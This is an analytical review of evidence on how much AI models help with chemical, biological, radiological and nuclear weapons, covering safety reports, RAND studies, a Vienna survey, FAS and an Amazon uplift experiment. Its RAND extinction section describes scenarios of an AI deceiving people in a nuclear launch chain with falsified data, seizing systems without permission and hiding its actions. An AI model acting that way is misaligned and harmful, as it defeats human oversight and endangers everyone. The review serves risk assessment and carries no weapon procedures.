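Both uses make sense, because wide availability gives a model more to learn from but also raises the baseline that the model has to beat. Which effect matters more depends on whether the model can organise scattered information into something a user could not have put together alone. Because of secrecy, models have less to learn from about nuclear weapon design, but anything secret that a model did work out would be a bigger gain over a web search.

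#### Radiological weapons

The argument is much weaker for radiological weapons, because radioactive sources are in ordinary civilian use. The 2025 report treats nuclear and radiological weapons as one category and does not specifically discuss radioactive sources.

Past plots give the third premise some support. In the cases that Gupta and colleagues counted, plotters used an agent in 55% of the chemical plots, 26% of the biological ones and 7% of the radiological ones. Something evidently stops most radiological plotters. It could be the difficulty of getting a source, but it could equally be the danger of handling one, lack of skill or good police work, and the totals do not distinguish between these.

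The difficulty of getting the materials is a good reason to rank nuclear weapons low, but only a fair reason to rank radiological weapons low. A low ranking for radiological weapons might still be right for other reasons. Their likely toll is much smaller, and if they demand less expertise than the other kinds, AI has less to add. Anyone who relies on these reasons should say so, because they are separate from the argument about materials.

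#### States

The argument hardly applies to a government that already has fissile material or can produce it, since only design and engineering remain. The 2025 report describes AI as helping novices and experts, and it mentions state programmes mainly to show how hard chemical and biological weapons are to produce and deliver. It does not cover what a state with a nuclear programme could do with a capable model.

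Their wording also limits the claim. They compare the risk of AI "expanding access" to weapons, and a nuclear-armed state already has access. Even if the ranking is correct, AI could make the world more dangerous by helping such a state build better warheads or build them faster.

The argument from materials is a good reason to rank nuclear weapons low for terrorists and other groups without a state's facilities. It does not apply to states, and it needs separate evidence to cover radiological weapons.

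### The evidence on biology

The gap between the rankings also widened because evidence about biology accumulated quickly. Most of the new evidence in the 2025 edition came from tests of o1, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, plans for biological weapons that people made with earlier models were not significantly better than plans made with the internet alone.

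Evaluators rated o1's plans better than those of experts with doctorates 72% of the time. They also preferred o1's laboratory instructions to the experts' 80% of the time. The figure for GPT-4, a 2023 model, was 55%, close to the 50% expected if the two were equally good. Accuracy at spotting errors in laboratory plans rose from 57% to 73%. On questions about releasing a biological weapon, accuracy rose from 15% for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 80% for o1 four months later.

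These are large changes, but all the figures come from OpenAI's own tests, and none measures uplift. OpenAI had not tested how useful o1 was to novices, and nobody had published a test of how well novices carried out laboratory work under a model's instruction. The model also left out important safety information, such as when to wear protective equipment, so someone who followed its instructions might have been hurt. It scored 100% and 80% on simulated tasks in mass production and delivery, but nobody outside the company can tell how realistic those tests were without details of them.

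The most striking later result comes from a study that Bengio and colleagues cite in the 2026 edition, in which o3, another OpenAI model, scored higher than 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. In the October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues note that the questions drew on knowledge that virologists themselves consider rare.

This result, like the British AI Security Institute's troubleshooting tests, weakens the case for counting on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Because the two agree, the finding doesn't depend on one set of questions. But diagnosing a fault in a protocol is easier than carrying the protocol out, and neither result shows that a novice could carry one out.

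The International AI Safety Report 2026 described the evidence of actual uplift as mixed. In one recent study, a developer found that a model without the usual safeguards helped people substantially, compared with a group that had only the internet, on harmless tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found small effects or none, generally without statistical significance.

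The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. The earlier studies used weaker models and few participants, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. Their participants may also have been unlike real attackers. These weaknesses are a reason to give the newer result more weight, but it comes from a single study by a company testing its own product. Bengio and colleagues want larger studies before they treat the finding as confirmed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had helped pay for one but had not reported results when they wrote.

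Besides language models, the 2026 edition covers specialised AI tools trained on biological data. Researchers had used one to generate a heavily modified virus from scratch, the first AI design of a whole genome, although the virus infects bacteria, not people. In another study, researchers rated 23% of the best-performing biological tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those, or about 14% of the best tools, were fully open source. Only 3% of 375 biological tools surveyed had any safeguards.

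AI agents can now operate some of these tools for a user who types requests in plain language, but nobody knows how much this helps a beginner. Bengio and colleagues report a wider dispute about whether AI mostly makes existing experts more efficient or enables people to attempt work they could not have attempted before. The answer substantially affects the size of the biological risk, because novices far outnumber experts, but experts start much closer to success.

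The passages on weapons in these editions contain no comparable figures for nuclear or radiological weapons. Biology therefore rose on evidence about biology alone, without a comparison showing that AI's help with nuclear weapons had stayed the same. AI models' knowledge of nuclear engineering may have improved just as fast since 2024. The argument from materials gives a reason to think that such an improvement would matter less, but it doesn't show that none occurred.

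### The Key Updates and the 2026 edition

The October 2025 update has a section headed "Biological risk" but none on chemical, radiological or nuclear risk. The writers chose risk areas where significant new evidence had emerged, so the selection shows where research was moving rather than which weapon they judged worst. A risk that nobody had studied would not have qualified, and nuclear weapons went unassessed in 2024 because studies were lacking.

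The updates mention nuclear and radiological weapons only in the phrase "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear". In October Bengio and colleagues wrote that several developers had added safeguards to prevent misuse of their models' knowledge of all four. In November they gave a narrower reason: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out that their new models might help someone create biological weapons. The October wording therefore doesn't show that the developers had found a nuclear danger.

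The description of one model narrowed in the same way. The October update reports that Google DeepMind had found an early warning sign in the CBRN knowledge of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues call this an alert for chemical and biological risk. Companies often file their biological results under "CBRN", so the label is poor evidence that anyone has measured nuclear or radiological risk.

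The November update lists the same four types of weapon, along with cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour, as the main subjects of AI companies' safety frameworks, but does not rank them. At least 12 companies had such a framework by then. Bengio and colleagues found that many frameworks do not explicitly connect a model's capabilities to their possible effects in the world. Without that connection, readers cannot tell whether a framework's writers expect more harm from one weapon than from another.

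The "Biological and chemical risks" section of the 2026 edition contains neither the 2025 ranking nor the reason for it. The section mentions nuclear weapons once, in a description of what Anthropic's safety policy covers. The whole edition has a narrower scope, "emerging risks" that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and this could explain the omission. But its examples of what the narrower scope leaves out are bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, not nuclear weapons. The ranking may have been dropped because it was no longer believed, because it seemed too obvious to repeat, or to save space. The 2026 edition therefore doesn't confirm that the nuclear risk is lower.

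In 2025, the relative ease of getting materials had set biological and chemical weapons apart from nuclear ones. By 2026, the difficulty of getting materials was a reason to doubt how much AI increased the biological and chemical risk. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts still see significant obstacles for novices in acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures.

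The two statements are compatible, because something can be easier to get than plutonium and still be hard to get. "Relatively easy" was a comparison with nuclear material, so quoting it alone makes biological weapons sound easier than the writers probably intended. Obstacles to getting both remain in 2026, but they are much higher for nuclear weapons.

### The neglect of chemical weapons and toxins

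The *International AI Safety Report* has covered biological and chemical weapons under one heading since January 2025, but it has presented less evidence on chemical weapons. The 2025 report itself criticized AI risk assessments for often considering only very destructive possibilities, such as pandemics, and overlooking the spread of chemical weapons and toxins.

Their complaint rests first on the law. Countries that have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention must prevent the development and use of any such weapon, including one that would kill ten people. An assessor who ranks threats by their worst case will put pandemics first and may never get to the other threats. These governments cannot ignore those threats, so the ranking may be of limited use to them. Past attacks also support the complaint, since chemical plots far outnumber biological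 ones.

The 2025 edition shows the same imbalance. Its chart of AI progress on weapons-related tasks has eleven lines. Six are for language models, and all of these concern biological weapons. The other five are for models trained on biological data, and the report links only one of them to chemical weapons. That line shows how accurately models predict the way proteins bind to small molecules, which rose from 42% to 90% during 2024. Drug designers need the same predictions, so even this line is only indirect evidence about chemical weapons.

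Ease of access cannot by itself explain why biological weapons get more attention than chemical ones. The argument is that both are of particular concern because materials and information are easier to get, and that "as a result" biological weapons took centre stage at AI safety summits. By that reasoning, chemical weapons would have been there too. The missing reason must be the scale of a possible pandemic. These assessments therefore seem to rank chemical weapons below biological ones because of scale, and nuclear weapons low because of access, even though scale alone would put nuclear weapons near the top.

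In 2026, Bengio and colleagues noted that chemical evaluations had still received less attention than biological ones. This should be easier to fix than the lack of nuclear evidence, because chemistry offers harmless stand-in tasks, such as their example of making a pharmaceutical. It is hard to think of a harmless equivalent for handling fissile material.

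## RAND's studies of biological and nuclear risk

Public evidence on AI and biological weapons is plentiful partly because research institutes chose to produce it. RAND, an American nonprofit institute that studies public policy, made that choice early. Its published tests of how AI might help weapon makers are about biology. A lack of nuclear expertise cannot explain this focus, since RAND is probably best known for its cold war work on preventing nuclear catastrophe. A RAND team did compare nuclear war with engineered pathogens in 2025, but as part of a study of whether AI could cause human extinction.

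### The red-team study of 2023 and 2024

For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) ran a red-team exercise in which people played attackers planning a biological attack, to find out what real attackers could do. They were particularly concerned about biology because individuals and nonstate groups can use AI tools, and because COVID-19 had shown how much damage even a moderate pandemic can do. RAND described the project in 2023, before it had results, and published them in January 2024.

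According to a RAND newsletter, teams of experts played malicious nonstate actors and planned an attack in a realistic scenario. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Each team had seven weeks, and no member could spend more than 80 hours on the task, though a real group could take years.

RAND then compared how viable the plans were and found no measurable benefit from the models. Plans from the teams with a model were marginally less viable, DailyAI reported, and no team, with or without a model, produced a workable one. The models wrote troubling text about biological attacks, but it often matched material already online, where the other teams could also find it.

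In the study's abstract, RAND stated that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. RAND's newsletter went further and suggested that the models did not increase the risk at all. The abstract's wording is safer, because a study can fail to detect an effect that exists.

Mouton and colleagues acknowledged a weakness that makes this more likely. As a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, pointed out, they warned that their method was sensitive to who happened to be in each team. They wanted future studies to use more researchers and more models, and to remove unhelpful sources of variation. The standard error of a difference between two groups shows why this matters:

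standard error = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The standard error of the difference between two groups' average scores is s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where s is how much scores typically vary between teams, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of teams in the two groups. In an invented example where scores vary by 1.5 points and each group has five teams, the standard error is 1.5 × √0.4, or about 0.95 points. Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they rule out chance, so they would usually miss a real gain of one point. Doubling the number of teams would cut the standard error only to about 0.67 points.

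The result is also harder to interpret because every plan failed. If a model turns a hopeless plan into a merely bad one, the plan's score goes up but the chance of a successful attack hardly changes. The study used experts, and a model that adds little to an expert's plan might add a good deal to a beginner's. It also covered only planning, so it could not have shown whether a model helps with laboratory work.

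The null result is good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 did not make attack planning much easier for capable people, but poor evidence about later models. Mouton said that a model's failure to close the knowledge gap today did not mean that it never would. The later results for o1 and from the British AI Security Institute's study of non-experts were much less reassuring. These tests measured different things from RAND's, so they do not show that the 2024 study was wrong.

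### The argument over tacit knowledge

Brent and McKelvey (2025) reached a much more worrying conclusion in RAND's next major paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argued that models released in 2024 could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. They circulated a preprint in June 2025, and RAND published the paper on 31 December.

Brent and McKelvey's main argument in the preprint is that safety assessments underestimate the risk because they wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. They also think that the standard tests of models are inadequate, so a reassuring score can create a false sense of security.

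The RAND researchers first cited a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive. They also looked at past efforts to document the steps for producing contagious viruses. From these examples they listed what a person needs to succeed at a technical project of this kind, and argued that a language model can describe those elements in words. They then discussed recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA with Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They judged the models' guidance accurate and considered the case applicable to other viruses.

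The Norwegian case refutes the claim that nobody can do difficult chemistry without long laboratory practice. But it is weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed, because Brent and McKelvey chose a man who succeeded, and people who tried something similar and gave up would seldom become case studies. Extending the case from explosives to virology also requires separate evidence, because growing a virus involves living cells, which may fail for reasons a beginner cannot see. Taken at face value, the case supports more concern about chemical weapons and explosives at least as directly as about pathogens.

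Brent and McKelvey conducted the dialogues themselves, so they could tell a good answer from a bad one, which a beginner often cannot. They did not compare the models with an internet search, so the dialogues do not measure uplift. They also did not have a novice follow the guidance, though a randomised laboratory trial published in 2026 has since tested novices directly.

The two RAND studies are therefore less contradictory than they look. Mouton and colleagues measured the difference that a model made to expert plans, while Brent and McKelvey examined whether a model's instructions were correct. A model could give correct instructions and still make no difference to the plans. The studies also tested different models, and some of the change in RAND's position probably reflects improvements in the models between 2023 and late 2024.

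If Brent and McKelvey are right that words can replace much of the hands-on skill, the gap between biological and nuclear risk would widen, even if models could explain nuclear engineering equally well. The poliovirus case started with DNA made from commercial orders, so skill may be the main thing a biological attacker lacks. A nuclear attacker with the same guidance would still lack fissile material.

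Brent and McKelvey wanted new tests built around the structure of a whole task, which would show whether a model can guide a user through each element of success. Developers could also use such tests to train dangerous answers out of a model before release. But Brent and McKelvey doubted that better tests would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, and thought broader measures might be needed.

McKelvey also worked on making biological tests cheaper. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied automated grading because human experts are slow and expensive. They tested models on factual questions and on writing protocols for common laboratory techniques. RAND has published no equivalent work on nuclear weapons.

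### Nuclear war and pathogens as causes of extinction

RAND (2024), an assessment of global catastrophic risks, covered nuclear war, pandemics and AI as separate dangers. Emily Lathrop was one of its two researchers on AI, and Alvin Moon was one of its two on nuclear war. In May 2025, they and Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which treated nuclear weapons and pathogens as means that an AI might use.

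Vermeer described the method in the Scientific American essay *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Forecasters often put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 somewhere between 0 and 10%, but his team doubted that such figures help policymakers. They instead tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they excluded catastrophes that left survivors able to rebuild. The team analyzed scenarios on paper, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) called the exercise a wargame.

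The team worked through three of them.

| Scenario | Main obstacle to extinction | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Too few warheads to kill a large and dispersed population | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | Isolated communities would survive the first outbreak | Possible, but the team could not say whether it was likely |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | Making enormous quantities of gas without discovery | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

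The team considered three ways AI could lead to nuclear war. A government might deliberately put AI into its chain of launch decisions. An AI might deceive the people in that chain with propaganda about an adversary or falsified technical data. Or an AI might take control of the relevant systems without permission, most likely through computer networks.

None of the routes led to extinction. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 warheads, but Vermeer argued that even if an AI fired them all, it could not hit everyone directly. Explosions over the places with the most fuel to burn would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Some people would probably survive and could eventually restore the population.

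Pathogens came out as more dangerous, but not by a simple calculation of lethality. The number of survivors, if a disease reached everyone, would be

survivors = 8 billion × (1 − share killed)

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave 800,000 alive. Vermeer thought a few thousand survivors could be enough to revive the species. To leave only 4,000, a disease would have to kill 99.99995% of people, or all but one in two million. The team judged that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that came close to 100%, and that AI could spread them quickly around the world.

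The AI would find it harder to kill people whom the disease never reached. Communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find them. By then it might have stopped working, because it depends on power stations and data centres that need people to run them. In the report, as quoted by The Sociable, the team said that it could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk but could not rule out the possibility. Vermeer's essay is a little firmer and calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat.

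The ranking is also less clear-cut than the table suggests, because an attacker could combine methods. In the team's analysis, nuclear weapons could not cause human extinction alone, but a pathogen might not have to kill more than 99% of people if someone also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. Vermeer therefore recommended reducing nuclear arsenals as well as improving pandemic surveillance.

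In the third scenario, which the usual lists of AI-assisted weapons leave out, an AI would arrange the manufacture of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, could make the planet uninhabitable. On physical grounds, this was the strongest of the three threats and potentially refuted the team's hypothesis.

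Critics thought Vermeer's team had been too confident about human survival. Existential Risk Observatory argued in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that once people had lost control to an AI, it would have billions of years to carry out whatever plan it liked. Historical genocides show that those in control can kill a population with simple tools. If this is right, the comparison between warheads and viruses matters much less, because losing control is the decisive event. But the group largely assumed that event, while Vermeer's team was trying to work out what an AI would need to cause it and then keep operating.

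### Why this order does not apply to proliferation

The extinction report ranks pathogens above nuclear weapons, as do most assessments of AI-assisted weapon-making. But the report is about the risk of extinction, while those assessments are about how much AI could help someone make a weapon, so its ranking is not further evidence for theirs.

In RAND's nuclear scenario, an AI has to launch existing warheads or get someone else to launch them. Nuclear weapons rank low here because using all the warheads in the world would probably leave some people alive. The usual reason for ranking them low, the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, doesn't apply because the warheads already exist. The ranking therefore doesn't show how hard it would be for a terrorist group to build one bomb or how much a chatbot could help.

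Extinction studies and weapons assessments also measure harm differently. A nuclear explosion that killed 500,000 people in a city would not be an extinction event, and neither would a pathogen that killed 80 million, or 1% of humanity, but both would be among the worst outcomes a weapons assessment could consider. If a state used AI to build its first ten warheads, the extinction analysis would hardly change, even though nonproliferation officials try to prevent this.

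The studies also give AI different roles. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to exterminate humanity: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide its actions, and the ability to survive without human maintenance. An AI model that helps a person make a weapon needs none of these. The person supplies the intent and does the physical work, so the model only has to give useful advice. The extinction report's conclusions therefore don't show how much AI raises the risk of someone making a weapon.

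### The gap on nuclear and radiological weapons

RAND does not appear to have published a nuclear or radiological counterpart to its biological red-team study, and its later work added to the imbalance. In February 2025, RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit originally concerned with nuclear threats, held a workshop on AI and biology alongside the AI summit in Paris. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports on the workshop.

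By 2026 RAND was working more on responses to the biological risk. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a workshop with the organisation Helena, where participants drew up protective measures, early plans for carrying them out and a division of responsibilities. In August, Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) covered a RAND report with nine strategies against people who might use AI to design and release a biological weapon. The report described the risk as potentially catastrophic but manageable if governments, scientists, health authorities and technology companies develop suitable safeguards.

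RAND also used a biological threat to rehearse government decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises built around the scenario "Viral Uplift", part of a series about the aftermath of artificial general intelligence. The capabilities it proposes include better biological surveillance and early warning, monitoring of proliferation, and stronger intelligence work. The last two could also help against a nuclear programme.

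RAND's greater coverage of biology amounts to a ranking, and a fairly strong one given its long experience with nuclear weapons. RAND gives no clear reason for the gap. Mouton and colleagues explained why biology worried them, but not why nuclear weapons did not. RAND's researchers may regard the scarcity of fissile material as decisive, do their nuclear work for clients who keep it secret, or find it easier to get funding for biology.

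The main exception is *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, April 2026), which covers all four kinds of weapon. Hersman and colleagues used five workshops with specialists in AI safety and weapons deterrence to draw up a research agenda for US defence policy. Their summary does not rank the weapons. They consider states as well as nonstate groups, and propose research on how AI could affect arms races, the balance between attack and defence, and stability between the United States and China.

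## Expert comparisons and tests that cover more than one kind of weapon

Most of the evidence for ranking biological weapons first comes from studies of biology alone, which can't show how much AI would help with other weapons if researchers studied them as closely. A few projects have used one method to assess several kinds of weapon, and their results conflict. Specialists surveyed for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a non-governmental organisation, expected AI to change nuclear weapons less than biological or chemical ones. But in an experiment with more than 500 novices, an AI model helped most clearly with radiological attacks, and biological attacks raised the least concern.

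### The Vienna survey

For *Revolution or Evolution?* (2025), Bajema and Zarka spent a year studying how AI might affect nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body that deals with weapons of mass destruction, funded the work. Bajema and Zarka read the literature, interviewed specialists and sent out a survey of about 150 questions, some answered on a rating scale and others in writing. They then held a workshop on the results.

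Bajema and Zarka give the number of people who answered each question but no overall total. Each nuclear question received 20 to 42 answers, each biological question 29 to 53 and each chemical question 17 to 34. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries. Bajema and Zarka favoured people who advise or support government decision-makers, because they considered much of the published work speculative. Radiological weapons had no category of their own.

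The survey directed people to the sections that matched their expertise and interests, so the same group did not judge all three weapons. If nuclear specialists are more sceptical of new technology than biologists are, that will appear in the results as a difference between the weapons. Bajema and Zarka also summarise the answers in phrases such as "most respondents agreed" and don't publish average ratings, so readers can't tell how much the answers differed between weapons.

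The conclusions in the main text are similar for all three kinds of weapon. Respondents thought AI would speed up the work of people who already have skill and money but would not bring novices up to their level. They thought it could make parts of a nuclear weapons programme more efficient but could not produce fissile material. It could also speed up early research on biological weapons, but living organisms would still be hard to grow and keep stable. Bajema and Zarka expected small gains for chemical weapons, partly because existing methods for traditional agents already work and attackers have little reason to innovate.

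The appendix covers the same weapons stage by stage. It distinguishes predictive AI, which finds patterns in data to forecast or classify, from generative AI, which produces new text or designs. Its assessments are summarized below.

| Stage | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and design | Simulations, design trade-offs and searches of open literature | Protein and agent design, where AI changes most | Predicting toxicity and proposing new compounds |
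| Acquisition | Finding weak points in supply chains and among staff | Finding sources and deceiving suppliers | Finding suppliers and getting round export controls |
| Production | More efficient manufacturing and maintenance | Better growing conditions and more automation | Better process control and more automation |
| Weaponisation | Simulation in place of some physical tests | Predicting stability, though little relevant data exists | Help with designing devices, though experts must still test them |
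| Delivery | Navigation, targeting and early warning | Weather forecasts, planning and disinformation | Weather forecasts, planning and disinformation |

The availability of data explains much of the difference between the columns. Bajema and Zarka assume that AI can help directly only where the relevant work has been turned into data. Biologists and chemists have done this on a huge scale for commercial reasons, but the critical details of nuclear design remain secret.

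That secrecy may not last. Bajema and Zarka point out that as nuclear programmes digitise their design information, hackers could use AI to help steal it, and that the stolen information would be most useful to a government that already had plutonium.

According to the appendix, established nuclear powers would gain little from AI in weapon design because they have already refined their designs. States new to nuclear weapons might gain more, especially if they combined AI with 3D printing and robotics, which could shorten a programme and make it harder to detect. Most other public assessments lack this kind of judgement about states. For biological weapons, the non-state attackers who gain most would be those with intermediate expertise, such as scientists who know their field but not how to make a weapon. Nobody has publicly tested these opinions, but they suggest that studies of novices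 may test the people whom AI helps least.

#### How the survey ranks the weapons

The appendix is more alarming than the main text. According to the main text, AI does not fundamentally change what less skilled groups can do with biological weapons. According to the appendix, AI's effect on biological and chemical weapons over the coming decade is "potentially transformative", while its effect on nuclear weapons is more gradual. They differ partly because the main text mostly describes the present. The appendix still amounts to an explicit ranking that puts nuclear weapons below the other two, but it doesn't put biological weapons clearly above chemical ones.

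The appendix is weakest on acquiring nuclear material, the stage that matters most for the nuclear ranking. Its entry on how generative AI could help at this stage is a word-for-word copy of its entry on research, which is about searching the scientific literature for weapon designs. The survey therefore adds specialist support for ranking nuclear weapons low, but little new analysis of whether AI could help someone get the material.

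Bajema and Zarka conclude that the literature exaggerates the biological danger and may overlook equally serious dangers from nuclear and chemical weapons. They think analysts concentrate on what AI would enable attackers to do and neglect whether anyone wants to do it. Their interviewees complained that risk analysts expect attackers to be unusually inventive, when most attackers stick to methods they know.

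Their nuclear example, however, concerns nuclear-armed states that use AI for early warning and targeting, not the making of weapons. Their point about intent does support ranking chemical weapons higher, because past plotters chose chemicals far more often than pathogens.

### What the Federation of American Scientists adds

Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in 1945. FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) draws on workshops with more than 300 people, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, funded it. FAS analyses every danger with the same formula:

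risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is in turn intent multiplied by capability. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let an attack succeed, and consequence means the harm that follows. The formula therefore includes intent, as Bajema and Zarka want. But FAS treats it as a guide to thinking, not a literal equation, and doesn't fill in any numbers.

FAS thinks AI can speed up parts of biological weapons work, including some aspects of designing an agent, but that laboratory skill and materials remain serious obstacles. Its worst case is an attack that develops faster than health authorities can detect it, trace it and respond. The harm would be very large and long-lasting, and would severely affect economies and political institutions.

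FAS considers AI unlikely to enable non-state groups to build advanced nuclear weapons in the near term. It worries more about attacks on nuclear facilities and dirty bombs, which spread radioactive material. AI could help attackers plan and coordinate, which would leave access to material as their main obstacle. Even an attack that killed few people could cause panic and lasting economic damage. For states, FAS's worst case is an error in the systems that warn of nuclear attack.

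FAS does not rank biological against nuclear weapons. It comes closest when it calls cyberattacks perhaps "the most immediate and scalable pathway" to a worst-case outcome. Its project did not set out to cover chemical weapons.

Bajema and Zarka, the Vienna authors, agree with FAS that AI won't give terrorists a nuclear weapon soon, but the two assessments define their categories differently. Bajema and Zarka assess nuclear weapons without radiological ones, so their verdict rests mainly on how hard it is to get fissile material. FAS puts the two together, and most of the terrorist danger it describes under the joint heading is radiological. A reader who compared only the headings might think FAS was more worried than Bajema and Zarka about terrorists building nuclear bombs.

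The two sources also differ over unskilled attackers. Many of the specialists whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed thought that anyone who needed AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't act on the answers. FAS stresses that fairly unsophisticated groups now have tools for analysis and planning that once belonged to well-resourced institutions. They disagree partly because Bajema and Zarka avoided speculative scenarios, while FAS used worst cases as stress tests, and a worst case in biology is a pandemic.

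A 2026 Delphi survey led by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's responses. Its results can't be used to rank nuclear threats against biological and chemical ones, because it put cyberattacks and every kind of weapon into one category. The experts gave that category a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years on the current course, and 12% with mitigation.

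Almost any ranking is compatible with these figures. Suppose that catastrophes from cyberattacks (probability c) and from weapons (probability w) are independent. Then

1 − (1 − c)(1 − w) = 0.21

If c is 20%, w is only about 1.3%, but if c is 2%, w is about 19%. Even a precise value for w would not show how much of it was biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear. The survey is evidence that many experts take these dangers seriously as a group, but it provides no evidence for ranking them.

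### An experiment with all four kinds of weapon

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights went beyond asking for opinions and tested a single unnamed model before its release. They invited more than 7,000 people, checked the qualifications of those who registered and ended up with 527 participants across the four domains.

Each participant received a target, an agent, a budget and a page about the attacker to impersonate, and wrote a plan. One group had only the internet, a second had the model from the start, and a third worked for a day with the internet and then revised the same plan with the model. Gupta and colleagues could therefore measure both "generative" uplift, the gain from using the model to write a plan from scratch, and "revisionist" uplift, the gain from using it to improve an existing plan.

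At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorism or crime graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. A gain counted as material only if it appeared in both new and revised plans. Gupta and colleagues also used a stricter test of statistical significance because they compared many scores, and enough comparisons will produce some large differences by chance.

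They set further thresholds for the quality and reliability of the plans. The quality threshold, which was the same in every domain, required experts to rate at least 10% of the sampled material as good as an expert's teaching. The reliability thresholds differed by domain because they were based on past cases. For example, 55% of the recorded chemical plots had led to the use of an agent, so chemical plans had to reach an estimated 55% chance of delivering the weapon.

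| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | No | No | Yes | No |
| Share rated expert level or better | 69% | 19% | 68% | 26% |
| Chance of delivery, technical experts | 11% | 7% | 23% | 8% |
| Chance of delivery, operational experts | 23% | 25% | 25% | 14% |
| Threshold for delivery | 55% | 26% | 7% | 17% |
| Chance of mass casualties, lower of the two panels | 11% | 2.6% | 21% | Not assessed |
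| Threshold for mass casualties | 3% | 4% | 2% | None |

For nuclear weapons, "delivery" here means getting stolen material to its destination. A domain passed the delivery threshold only if both panels' estimates passed it. Only radiological plans passed every test.

#### How much the thresholds decide

Few radiological plotters have ever used their material, so the delivery threshold for radiological weapons is very low, and a model can pass it with plans that would fall far short of the chemical threshold. All four domains would have passed with the radiological threshold of 7%, and none with the biological threshold of 26%. The low threshold is defensible for testing whether people with the model would do better than past plotters did. But 3 successes in 42 radiological plots is very little data for setting a threshold, and the thresholds don't rank the domains by danger.

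The operational experts, who generally worked across several domains, estimated almost the same chance of delivery for chemical, biological and radiological plans. Nearly all of the difference between domains comes from the technical experts. Each domain had its own technical panel, although the radiological and nuclear panels largely overlapped, so a strict panel of biologists could make biological plans look worse than radiological ones.

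The finding that the model helped more with radiological plans is much less affected by this problem than the delivery estimates are. Gupta and colleagues measured uplift by comparing plans within a domain, where the same panel graded those written with the model and those written without it, so a strict panel would mark down both.

The radiological result has a different weakness. The rule required a gain for both new and revised plans, but Gupta and colleagues describe a gain only for new radiological plans. The technical experts also gave radiological plans written with the model a 28% chance of delivery, compared with 17% for plans people revised with it. In a table comparing their work with earlier studies, Gupta and colleagues call the radiological result "slightly above" the threshold. It is best treated as a warning sign in one model, not as proof that AI helps most with radiological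 weapons.

The warning is still plausible, since radioactive sources are much easier to get than fissile material. Amazon responded to the result by updating its filters and training the model on examples aimed at the kinds of help the study had found. In a second test, the model no longer crossed the thresholds.

#### What the nuclear and biological results show

The nuclear participants played a black-market smuggler with $75,000 who had to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon and take it across a border. They did not plan a nuclear explosion, so the study does not show whether the model could help design a bomb.

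This study tested, on paper, the assumption that AI can't do much to help an attacker get fissile material, and found no meaningful uplift. The result covers one model and people with little nuclear training, who had one day to write a plan, or two if they revised it. An organised group with a contact inside a nuclear facility might get more help from a model. Still, the study is some of the only public evidence on this assumption, and it supports the usual ranking.

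The biological result seems to contradict the usual ranking, since biology came last for concern. It also seems to conflict with the British AI Security Institute's finding that non-experts with AI had much better odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. However, the two studies used different models and tasks. A model might greatly improve one laboratory protocol but add little to a whole attack plan, because most stages of the plan don't involve that protocol. Developers also tend to put the strongest safeguards on biology, which may have limited the model's answers more on biological questions than on radiological ones.

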